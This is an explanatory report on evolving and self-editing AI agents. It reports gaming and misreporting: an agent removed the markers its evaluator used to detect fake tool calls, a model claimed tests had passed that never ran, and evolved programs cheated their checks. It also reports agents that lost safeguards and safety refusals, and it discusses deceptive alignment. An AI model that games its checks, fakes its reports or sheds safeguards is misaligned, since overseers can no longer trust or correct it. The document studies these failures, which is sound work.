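Some of the rise on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 71.0%, came from switching to a stronger model rather than from evolution. To save money, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of the run and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. The comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine is more reliable, because both methods switched models at the same point.

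*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison to the Huxley-Gödel Machine. In one, an agent reads its own logs from two tasks, since a mistake that occurs in both is more likely to reflect a flaw in the agent than an accident. In the other, an agent that failed a task reads how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. The archive already contains these logs, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

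Both methods had 24 edits and 200 attempts at single tasks, and both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, for all the work. The last two rows show how the agents that evolved on Polyglot performed on benchmarks new to them.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
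| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder tasks) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Removing the comparison between lineages lowered the final Polyglot score to 74.6%, and removing the comparison between tasks lowered it to 79.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, solved 96.9% of the full benchmark when run in the harness evolved on Polyglot.

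These gains are large for only 24 edits, which suggests that the starting harness was holding the model back and that a few good changes were enough to fix this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that high costs limited them to few independent runs, so the exact differences between methods remain uncertain. They also note that the comparisons help only if the model can work out from the logs why an attempt failed.

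### Letting the agent change how it improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed, handwritten procedure for turning failures into instructions for the next edit. This works for programming, but getting better at writing poetry will not make an agent better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the improvement procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the hyperagent cannot change the parent-selection rule or the tests.

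In programming, this extra freedom did not help. Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain of 18.3 points, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 16.5. Each number is the median of five runs. The extra freedom did help in other fields. In one task, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. In another, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the final test was to write one for a movement it had not practised.

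| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Full hyperagents did significantly better than hyperagents with a fixed meta agent, which is good evidence that editing the meta agent helped. Their lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but full hyperagents did not need manual adaptation.

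Some of the evolved changes to the meta agent look like good research habits. One hyperagent wrote a program that records each generation's scores and calculates whether they are rising. Another change added a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, the agent wrote that an edit had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions and that the next edit should correct this.

The researchers then tested whether the evolved meta agents had become better at improving agents in general. They froze the meta agents from the paper-review and robot runs and gave them 50 iterations to improve an agent at grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a new task. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0, while the evolved hyperagents gained 0.630. Almost all of this gain came from the meta agent, since transferring it alone gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

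This is probably the clearest evidence so far that an AI system can evolve a better way to improve AI systems. But the size of the effect is misleading. The starting agent scored zero on mathematics because its answers were in the wrong format, so its score was a poor measure of its ability to grade. A meta agent could raise that score a lot at once by fixing the format, but would gain nothing until it did. The experiment shows that the evolved meta agents fixed this problem far more reliably, but not that they would keep improving a competent agent several times as fast.

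### Do the gains compound?

A self-improving system can build on its own improvements and still slow down. Suppose the first round of edits adds 10 points of ability and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the round before. If $r$ is less than 1, the total approaches

$$10 + 10r + 10r^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - r}$$

With $r = 0.6$, the total gain levels off at 25 points. A better improvement procedure could raise $r$ to 0.7 and the limit to 33 points, but progress would still level off. Gains accelerate only if $r$ is greater than 1. The Darwin Gödel Machine beat a version without self-editing, but this is weak evidence of acceleration, since a rise in $r$ from 0.6 to 0.7 could also explain it.

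Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test. They let hyperagents evolve on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, starting either from scratch or from hyperagents that had already evolved on the other tasks. The previously evolved hyperagents improved faster early on, but their final score of 0.640 was not statistically significantly higher than the 0.610 reached by those that started from scratch. Progress gets harder near the top of a benchmark, so the test could have missed some compounding. The researchers say that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

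The weak correlation that Wang and colleagues found also makes fast compounding less likely, at least under the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule, because selecting for higher scores only loosely selects for agents that produce better descendants.

A more basic limit is that the language model never changes. A harness can help a model use more of its ability, but the gains shrink once the main obstacles are gone. Replacing the model often improves results as much as evolving the harness. The best agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved for SWE-bench scored 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no further evolution. In 2026, Liu and colleagues' starting agent scored 68.3% before any evolution, although on a different sample of the benchmark.

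Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training code and train a new model to run on, but they did not attempt this because of the cost and complexity. Doing so would combine two currently separate lines of work. ASI-Evolve has improved parts of the training process but does not use the models it trains to run its own search, while the self-editing agents use their improved versions but do not train models.

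*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field. Existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. But studies up to September 2026 do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. According to the survey, the main obstacles are the quality of feedback, interactions between changes and the lack of independent validation.

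### Is evolution speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from a company's ordinary research, which looks quite different from these experiments. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

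METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The central estimate relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with great uncertainty. If the company is now moving at twice its old speed, then without AI's contribution it would be moving at about $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$ times that speed.

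The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Much of the evidence for a change of pace also comes from non-public models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He finds the acceleration unsurprising and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this.

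This process avoids the main limit of the self-editing agents because Anthropic keeps training new models, which its staff use to develop the next ones. It is a form of recursive self-improvement that still depends on people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

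There is no public evidence that evolutionary search contributed to this acceleration. A researcher who asks a model to write code, runs an experiment and decides what to try next is not running an evolutionary algorithm, even if the work involves trial and error. Anthropic may well use automated search for some jobs, such as making low-level code faster, as Google does with AlphaEvolve. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defends this by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

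AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is still the best public measurement of what evolutionary search has contributed to training a leading model. The experiments with self-editing agents make a larger contribution plausible, since a better harness makes the same model more useful to researchers. But a doubling of the pace at one company is evidence about AI assistance in general, and gives no reason to credit evolution in particular.

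## What happens when the score and the goal come apart?

An evolutionary algorithm contains no record of why people chose its fitness function. If one program scores 90 by doing its job and another scores 95 by fooling the test, the second gets more descendants. This kind of objective hacking has appeared in evolutionary experiments since at least the 1990s and still affects systems that evolve AI code. A separate, more speculative worry is that a system selected for a score could acquire goals of its own, as humans arguably did.

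### Why selection finds loopholes

A long search finds loopholes for the same reason that it finds solutions, because it tries many candidates and keeps the best. Suppose that one mutation in 1,000 produces an exploit and that mutations are independent. The chance that a search of $n$ mutations produces at least one exploit is

$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

which is 18% for 200 mutations and over 99.9% for 8,000. Someone who inspected 50 of the 8,000 programs at random would probably find nothing wrong, since only about eight contain the exploit. But selection picks the highest scorer, and an exploit can score higher than any honest solution.

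*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a single exploit can then take over the search. A program with an inflated score dominates parent selection, its descendants inherit the exploit, and the rest of the search becomes nearly worthless.

Loopholes are also often easier to reach than real solutions, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They asked researchers for first-hand accounts of evolution surprising them, received 90 and published 32. The accounts are detailed enough to show how searches go wrong, but they were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

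### Falling towers, deleted files and organisms that played dead

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some also somersaulted to get further. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

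A score can fail again after it has been fixed. In a later project, Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures became tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new winners scored almost ten times as high as before, but they didn't jump either. They were long, top-heavy poles that kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air.

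GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. One program sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers, and the tests checked only whether its output was in order. GenProg made it return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. A more thorough test would have caught the empty list, but it would not have helped against the deleted files because the candidate could change what the test depended on.

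The most unsettling case comes from researchers who use small self-copying programs to study evolution itself. Charles Ofria wanted to know how these digital organisms cope with frequent harmful mutations, so he tried to block the beneficial ones. Whenever an organism mutated, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

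Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves, so they passed the test and multiplied quickly outside it. He changed the test inputs to match the normal environment, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying in only some of their runs. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could multiply faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage in the normal environment and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

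These organisms did not understand the test, but any variant that was slow on the test inputs and fast elsewhere survived and outbred the others. A test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour when it has already been used to select the surviving candidates.

Some unexpected results are valid solutions rather than exploits, though. In another of the accounts, researchers used a search to find the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that walking with no foot touching the ground was impossible, but the search found a way for the robot to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. This met the requirement, and rules strict enough to exclude every surprise would have excluded it too.

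### The coding agent that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which more than doubled its benchmark scores by editing its own code, produced one of the best-documented cases of objective hacking in a modern AI system. The problem began with its underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it had run no tests but reported that six had passed in 0.001 seconds and declared the task finished. Sakana AI explains that these invented logs became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

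Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't fake tool calls. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its program added special markers to the log. A model that fakes a tool call tends to imitate the real calls in its input, including the markers, so a marker in the model's own text is a sign of a fake. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned up to one point for having no fake tool calls in the log and, if it had none, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

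The agents could not see the scoring code while they edited themselves, but they had instructions not to change the markers. The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two promising lineages:

- One reached 1.67 without objective hacking. Its agents first improved their records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting the faked passages from the model's text. This doesn't stop the model from inventing results, but it can keep them out of the agent's later input.
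- The other reached the perfect 2.0 after only two changes, by removing the markers. The agent's program now recorded tool use in a different format, which a comment in the code described as "structured format instead of text markers". The scoring code could no longer detect fake calls, so it gave full marks, although the model could still fake them.

The scoring code failed even though nobody had tampered with it. It relied on a log that the agent's own program wrote, and the agent was free to edit that program. The candidate that deleted GenProg's answer files exploited the same kind of weakness.

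Zhang and colleagues also found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the scoring code, though they give no figures. This is to be expected when a language model writes the mutations, because a model that can read the evaluator can work out what would fool it, while random mutations find a loophole only by luck. The experiment doesn't show whether the change to the markers was deliberate or just careless tidying, and selection rewards both equally.

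The researchers caught the change because the archive recorded every edit in the lineage. They warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure properties such as safety, a self-improving system could become more misaligned over successive generations.

### How often do evolved programs exploit their evaluators?

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system that optimises low-level kernels for graphics processors, claiming speedups of 10 to 100 times. According to Import AI (2025), an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that they had cheated the evaluation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI later built a tougher benchmark, and *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking,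 Verification, and Optimization* says that existing kernel benchmarks also have exploitable loopholes.

Oved and colleagues provide the best figures on how common such exploits are. They took the best program from each of 600 evolutionary runs and checked whether it had done its task, running programs again where the logs did not show this. GPT-5 mini wrote the mutations. On three of the five tasks, the evaluator accepted programs that had failed:

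| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs in which the best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Serving requests to a language model | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | A false price for the transfer | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
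| Heilbronn problem (arranging points) | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The rates range from 18% to zero, and the quality of the evaluator seems to explain much of the difference. The evaluators for the two geometry problems checked the whole output, so there was little to exploit. The language model also matters. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the mutations, all 118 winning transaction schedulers that the researchers checked were valid, but three winning transfer planners still gave a false price.

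A low rate per run can be misleading, because people usually keep the best program from many runs. With a rate of 3 in 120, the chance that a batch of 40 independent runs contains at least one exploit is

$$1 - \left(\frac{117}{120}\right)^{40} \approx 64\%$$

In the experiment, exploits inflated the best transaction-scheduling result for two of the three search methods. One result looked five times as good as independent sampling but was only 2% better once the researchers excluded the invalid programs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates reached its score.

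The false prices are harder to catch because running the program again gives the same wrong price. The simulator calculated the cost of each transfer plan from network data that the program itself submitted, so a program could deliver all the data while the simulator reported a fraction of the true cost. The researchers had to compare the submitted network with the real one.

An exploit can also be tiny. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs to save memory in language models by deleting some of the intermediate results a model stores for the text it has read. In one series of four runs, two produced winning programs with a reported score of 95.6, exactly what the model scores when nothing is deleted. Both programs lacked the same five characters in the line that selects which results to keep, so they kept everything, and the evaluator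 didn't check how much they had deleted. After the researchers put the characters back, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on the full benchmark with 88% of the stored results deleted.

By iteration 1,073, a later run of 1,500 iterations had found a program that scored 90.7 without cheating. By iteration 1,264, the search had replaced it with one that used the same trick to score 95.6. This time, the mutation had changed code that comments marked as off-limits. The software did not enforce that limit, and its standard prompt to the language model didn't mention it.

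Objective hacking is a particular problem when the evolved code builds or runs other AI systems. *Progress over Points* (2025) evolved code that trains a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible. Some programs gamed the score by changing the loss function. Anyone who trusted that score would adopt a worse training method for their next model. The researchers prevented this by making the evaluator use its own loss function. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program that had to spread work evenly across a model's specialised parts, called experts. It achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Exploits were also more frequent and subtler when the language model writing the code could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits.

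AlphaEvolve has the same problem in mathematics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a function may have to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only a limited number of points, so a candidate can dip below zero between them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, calls reward hacking a frequent failure pattern but gives no rate. One evolved program created a new kind of list and redefined what its length meant. Exploits remained common even though an AI critic checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started.

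Self-editing coding agents get their scores from benchmarks, which can often be hacked too. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Frontier models given only the task description could hack 323 of them, or 16%. The study didn't use evolution, so this figure measures how many tasks have a loophole, not how often an evolved agent would exploit one.

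### Could selection for a score produce other goals?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether evolution could produce an AI with good values, since it once produced human values. He warns that a powerful search may find a solution that satisfies its formal criteria but not what people implicitly expected. This applies whether the aim is an AI with human values or a perfectly obedient one. The risk would be smaller if the formal criteria captured everything people care about, but working out how to write such criteria is the problem that evolution would have to solve.

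Even good criteria may not be enough, because a system can score well while pursuing a different goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective that training selects for from the objective, if any, that the resulting system pursues. It uses human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but it produced people who want things like food, sex and status, and who rarely care how common their genes become. Pursuing these things usually led to children in the past, but with contraception it often doesn't.

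In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues collected, simulated agents had to learn which foods were safe and which were poisonous. The researchers always alternated safe and poisonous items, without realising that the order gave away the answer. The agents evolved to ignore the food and do the opposite of whatever had worked last time. This scored perfectly, and only a change in the order would have shown that the agents hadn't learned to tell the foods apart.

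Goals could diverge in a similar way. One coding agent might aim to write working programs, and another to make tests pass. If the tests are good, both agents behave the same and score the same, so selection doesn't favor the first. They behave differently only when the second finds a way to pass a test without writing a working program. A third agent might have some other goal but perform well because it expects people to change or discard it otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Ofria's organisms also behaved differently when tested, but selection produced that behavior without the organisms having any goal or plan.

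None of the cases in which an evolved program exploited its evaluator shows that the program had a goal. The program that was missing five characters, for example, did not have one. For evolved systems, the worry about learned goals therefore rests largely on the example of human evolution, and how much that example can tell us is disputed.

### Does the comparison with human evolution mislead?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects one influential use of the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly shoot ahead, much as human abilities did relative to the slow pace of biological evolution. Pope thinks human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary AI training.

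Natural selection shaped the genome, which sets up a brain and determines what it finds rewarding. Each animal then learned in a vast number of small steps, but almost all of that learning was lost when it died. Culture let humans pass on what they had learned, which made progress much faster. Gradient descent changes a model's weights directly and keeps what the model learns, so training has no comparable loss of learning to overcome. Pope argues that to recreate the human situation, a developer would have to do three unusual things: build an inner learner whose objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

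Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system that behaves differently in a new environment. People learn what they like from rewards during their own lives, and nobody grew up in the Stone Age and then moved to the modern world. Ancient and modern humans therefore resemble two separate training runs. If that's right, the drop in how many children people have is weak evidence of how one trained AI would behave after its release.

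The post won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which prompted a critical reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. The reply describes Pope's account of evolutionary history as somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on information and resources without genes in many ways. Young animals imitate their parents, for instance, and beavers inherit dams. This makes it less likely that evolution had left a huge, easy gain for human culture to exploit. But the reply mainly challenges Pope's explanation of how fast humans progressed, and it doesn't show that AI systems will acquire the wrong goals.

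The strength of Pope's objection about goals depends on what evolves. It is strongest for ordinary training by gradient descent, where people choose the objective and training changes the model's behaviour directly. It is weaker for the AI-generating algorithms that Clune proposes, whose outer and inner loops much more closely resemble natural selection and animal learning. Even then, people can write the inner objective, as they did when gradient descent trained each evolved image classifier on the correct labels. The process closely resembles human evolution only if the search also determines the learner's rewards and gives it a lot of room to learn unsupervised.

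Current self-editing agents are not in that position, because evolution changes only their harnesses, and any goals in their language models come from the original training. Selection could still favour instructions that make a model prioritise passing tests too heavily, but the more immediate problem is agents exploiting flaws in their evaluators. Learned goals would become a more serious concern if evolution also rewrote the objectives used to train the models. Human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants another, but a single example is little evidence of how likely that is.

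## Can people predict and understand what evolution produces?

An evolved system can do exactly what people wanted and still be hard to explain, because selection keeps whatever scores well, whether or not anyone can work out why. People can try to understand the system by reading it or testing it, but both methods have limits. Selection also tends to erode useful traits that the score doesn't measure, which can include safety behaviour.

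### A circuit that nobody fully understood

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known example, an evolved electronic circuit from 1996 that distinguishes a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. It ran on a chip of simple cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used 100 of these cells, and each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set what every cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. To score a candidate, a computer loaded it onto the real chip, fed in both tones and measured how much the average output voltage differed between them.

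The task was hard because the circuit had no clock and no outside parts for timing the signal. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while one wave of the slower tone lasted a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible. None of the 50 random circuits in the first generation could do it at all, but after about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

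Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked by holding cells at a constant value and checking whether it still did its job. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, so based on the wiring alone they should have had no effect. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but did not establish which.

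Engineers avoid such circuits. They divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts can affect each other, because otherwise they could not calculate what the whole would do. The evolutionary algorithm had no such restriction, so it could use physical effects that a designer would have excluded. These effects probably made the circuit unusually small, and they also made it hard to explain.

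It also tied the circuit to the conditions in which it had evolved. The circuit worked across the 10°C temperature range of the experiment, but its output began to flicker when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. Thompson expected it to fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips are exactly alike, but the paper reports only a milder test, in which he moved the circuit to a different corner of the same chip. Its fitness fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance there. Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, which would make robustness part of the fitness function.

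### Reading evolved weights and evolved code

If an expert with an oscilloscope can't work out how an evolved circuit specified by 1,800 bits works, a network with billions of evolved weights is far harder to understand. Comparing its weights before and after evolution helps little, because most of the changes are irrelevant to the task.

Evolved code is much easier to read. The Darwin Gödel Machine stores each change as a list of deleted and added lines. One change added a command that replaces a short passage of text only if the passage occurs exactly once. A programmer can understand this change in a few minutes and trace how many later agents inherited it. This is how the researchers caught the agent that had removed the tool-use markers.

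Someone who reads every change may still not understand the result, because changes can interact. A lineage with 500 changes contains 124,750 pairs that might do so. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic", which would make oversight harder. Their own agents were still small enough to check by hand.

Even short, readable text can mislead, because its effect depends on a language model that nobody can read. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) used GEPA, a tool that evolves prompts, to improve an agent that works with other people's apps and accounts. In three runs, GEPA kept the agent's rules about login details word for word, so a reviewer who looked only at those rules would have found nothing wrong. The final versions did no harm with the model they had evolved on, but two of them had turned the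 template for stored notes into an instruction to log in with whatever details the notes contained. With a weaker model, these two versions misused another person's login in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, while the starting version never did so in 80.

### What can testing establish?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will inevitably have to judge increasingly complex evolved AI by its behaviour, and that this makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Simple arithmetic supports them. If a system fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of a clean record is therefore

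$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes 3,000 trials without failing, people can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 0.1%, which could still mean close to 1,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use. Thompson could have tested the circuit a million times at its usual temperature without discovering that it went wrong when hot.

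An evolutionary algorithm makes this worse because it uses the tests to choose the survivors. Suppose that 1,000 candidates each fail 1% of the time and that each goes through 100 trials. The number with a perfect record will be about

$$1{,}000 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 366$$

All 366 still fail 1% of the time, or 10,000 times in a million uses. They passed the test by luck and are no safer than the candidates that failed it. If some candidates really were safer, they would be more likely to pass. One that fails 0.1% of the time, for example, has a 90% chance of passing, but many of the worse candidates would pass too.

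The 95% confidence also no longer holds when people pick a winner after seeing the results. By the formula, 100 trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below 3%. But if 1,000 candidates each failed exactly 3% of the time, about 48 would still pass all 100 trials, and anyone who chose one of them would wrongly conclude that its failure rate was below 3%. To restore the 95% confidence, people need to run new trials on the chosen candidate and not use the results to choose again.

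*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how large the resulting errors can be. Small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on questions the search had never used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Measuring the improvement on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

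### Traits that the score ignores

A fitness function cannot protect a trait that it doesn't measure. Mutations that damage the trait carry no penalty, and they may raise the score if the trait takes time or effort. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks permission on every request. Its optimised descendant lacks this check, so it keeps acting when the original would have stopped.

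So and colleagues studied this process in an agent whose notes sometimes contained another user's working login. The agent had four written safeguards against using such logins, such as labelling each note with its owner's name. In each generation, the researchers deliberately proposed deleting one of the remaining safeguards, and an acceptance rule kept the deletion if the new version solved more of 40 tasks than the old one.

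The safeguards hardly affected how many tasks the agent solved, so whether the rule accepted a deletion depended mostly on chance. It accepted 48% of the deletions, and in five of six runs the agent ended up without adequate protection. A stricter rule, which required a statistically significant improvement, accepted only 4%, and the agent kept adequate protection in all six runs.

Testing for harm does not fully solve the problem, because safeguards overlap. If two safeguards would each prevent the same harm, deleting one causes no change that a test can detect. In one run, the acceptance rule also rejected any version that caused new harm in the tests, but it still accepted three deletions of safeguards. The final agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs with its original model, at most 5% with two stronger models, and 57.5% with a weaker model that had relied on the missing safeguards.

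Safeguards that really do lower an agent's performance are harder to keep. In a second environment, where the agent deleted old files and other entries for a simulated computer service, the researchers could set the share of tasks that one safeguard made the agent fail. When that share was 15%, the strict rule kept all six agents protected with 20 tasks per test but none with 40.

The reason is that deleting such a safeguard improves the result on about 3 tasks out of 20, or 6 out of 40. If nothing gets worse, the statistical test requires at least 5 improvements, because the chance of five in a row from coin tosses is $0.5^5 \approx 3\%$, while the chance of four is over 6%. Testing on 40 tasks detects the gain more reliably, which makes the safeguard more likely to be removed. Better measurement does not prevent this, because the safeguard really does lower the score.

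These experiments show which deletions survive selection when someone keeps proposing them, but they are weak evidence of how often real systems lose their safeguards. Studies of agents that change themselves without anyone proposing deletions are better evidence of that.

### Safety behaviour lost during self-evolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how safety changes when agents improve themselves on ordinary tasks. They call any agent "self-evolving" if it changes its model, memory, tools or workflow through experience, so some of their systems have no population or explicit selection.

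One coding agent spent three rounds fixing software and stored the strategies it learned. None of the tasks in those rounds were harmful. Before the rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its memory, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

In another experiment, closer to an evolutionary algorithm, a program repeatedly varied an agent's workflow, scored the variants on programming problems and built on the better ones. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked innocent, since it only made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. But the combining step favored detailed answers, and more detail makes a malicious program more harmful.

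The losses can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, so a test at that point would have given no warning. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and as a result its safety had collapsed by round 60.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions brought its refusal rate back up from 54.4% to 66.9%. The study also found that agents wrote insecure tools and then reused them in 65.5% of cases on average. That experiment did not test the agents before they started evolving, so it shows that they were careless but not that they had become less safe.

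Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the cause. After agents based on seven language models collected experience from harmless tasks only, all seven carried out more harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. Longer prompts can also weaken a model's behaviour, so they also tested the agents with extra instructions of the same length in place of the stored experience. The table shows the share of harmful web-browsing requests that succeeded.

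| Model | No experience | With experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The length of the prompt made little difference, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues point out that experience from harmless tasks contains many examples of how to finish a job and none of when to refuse one. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused harmless requests.

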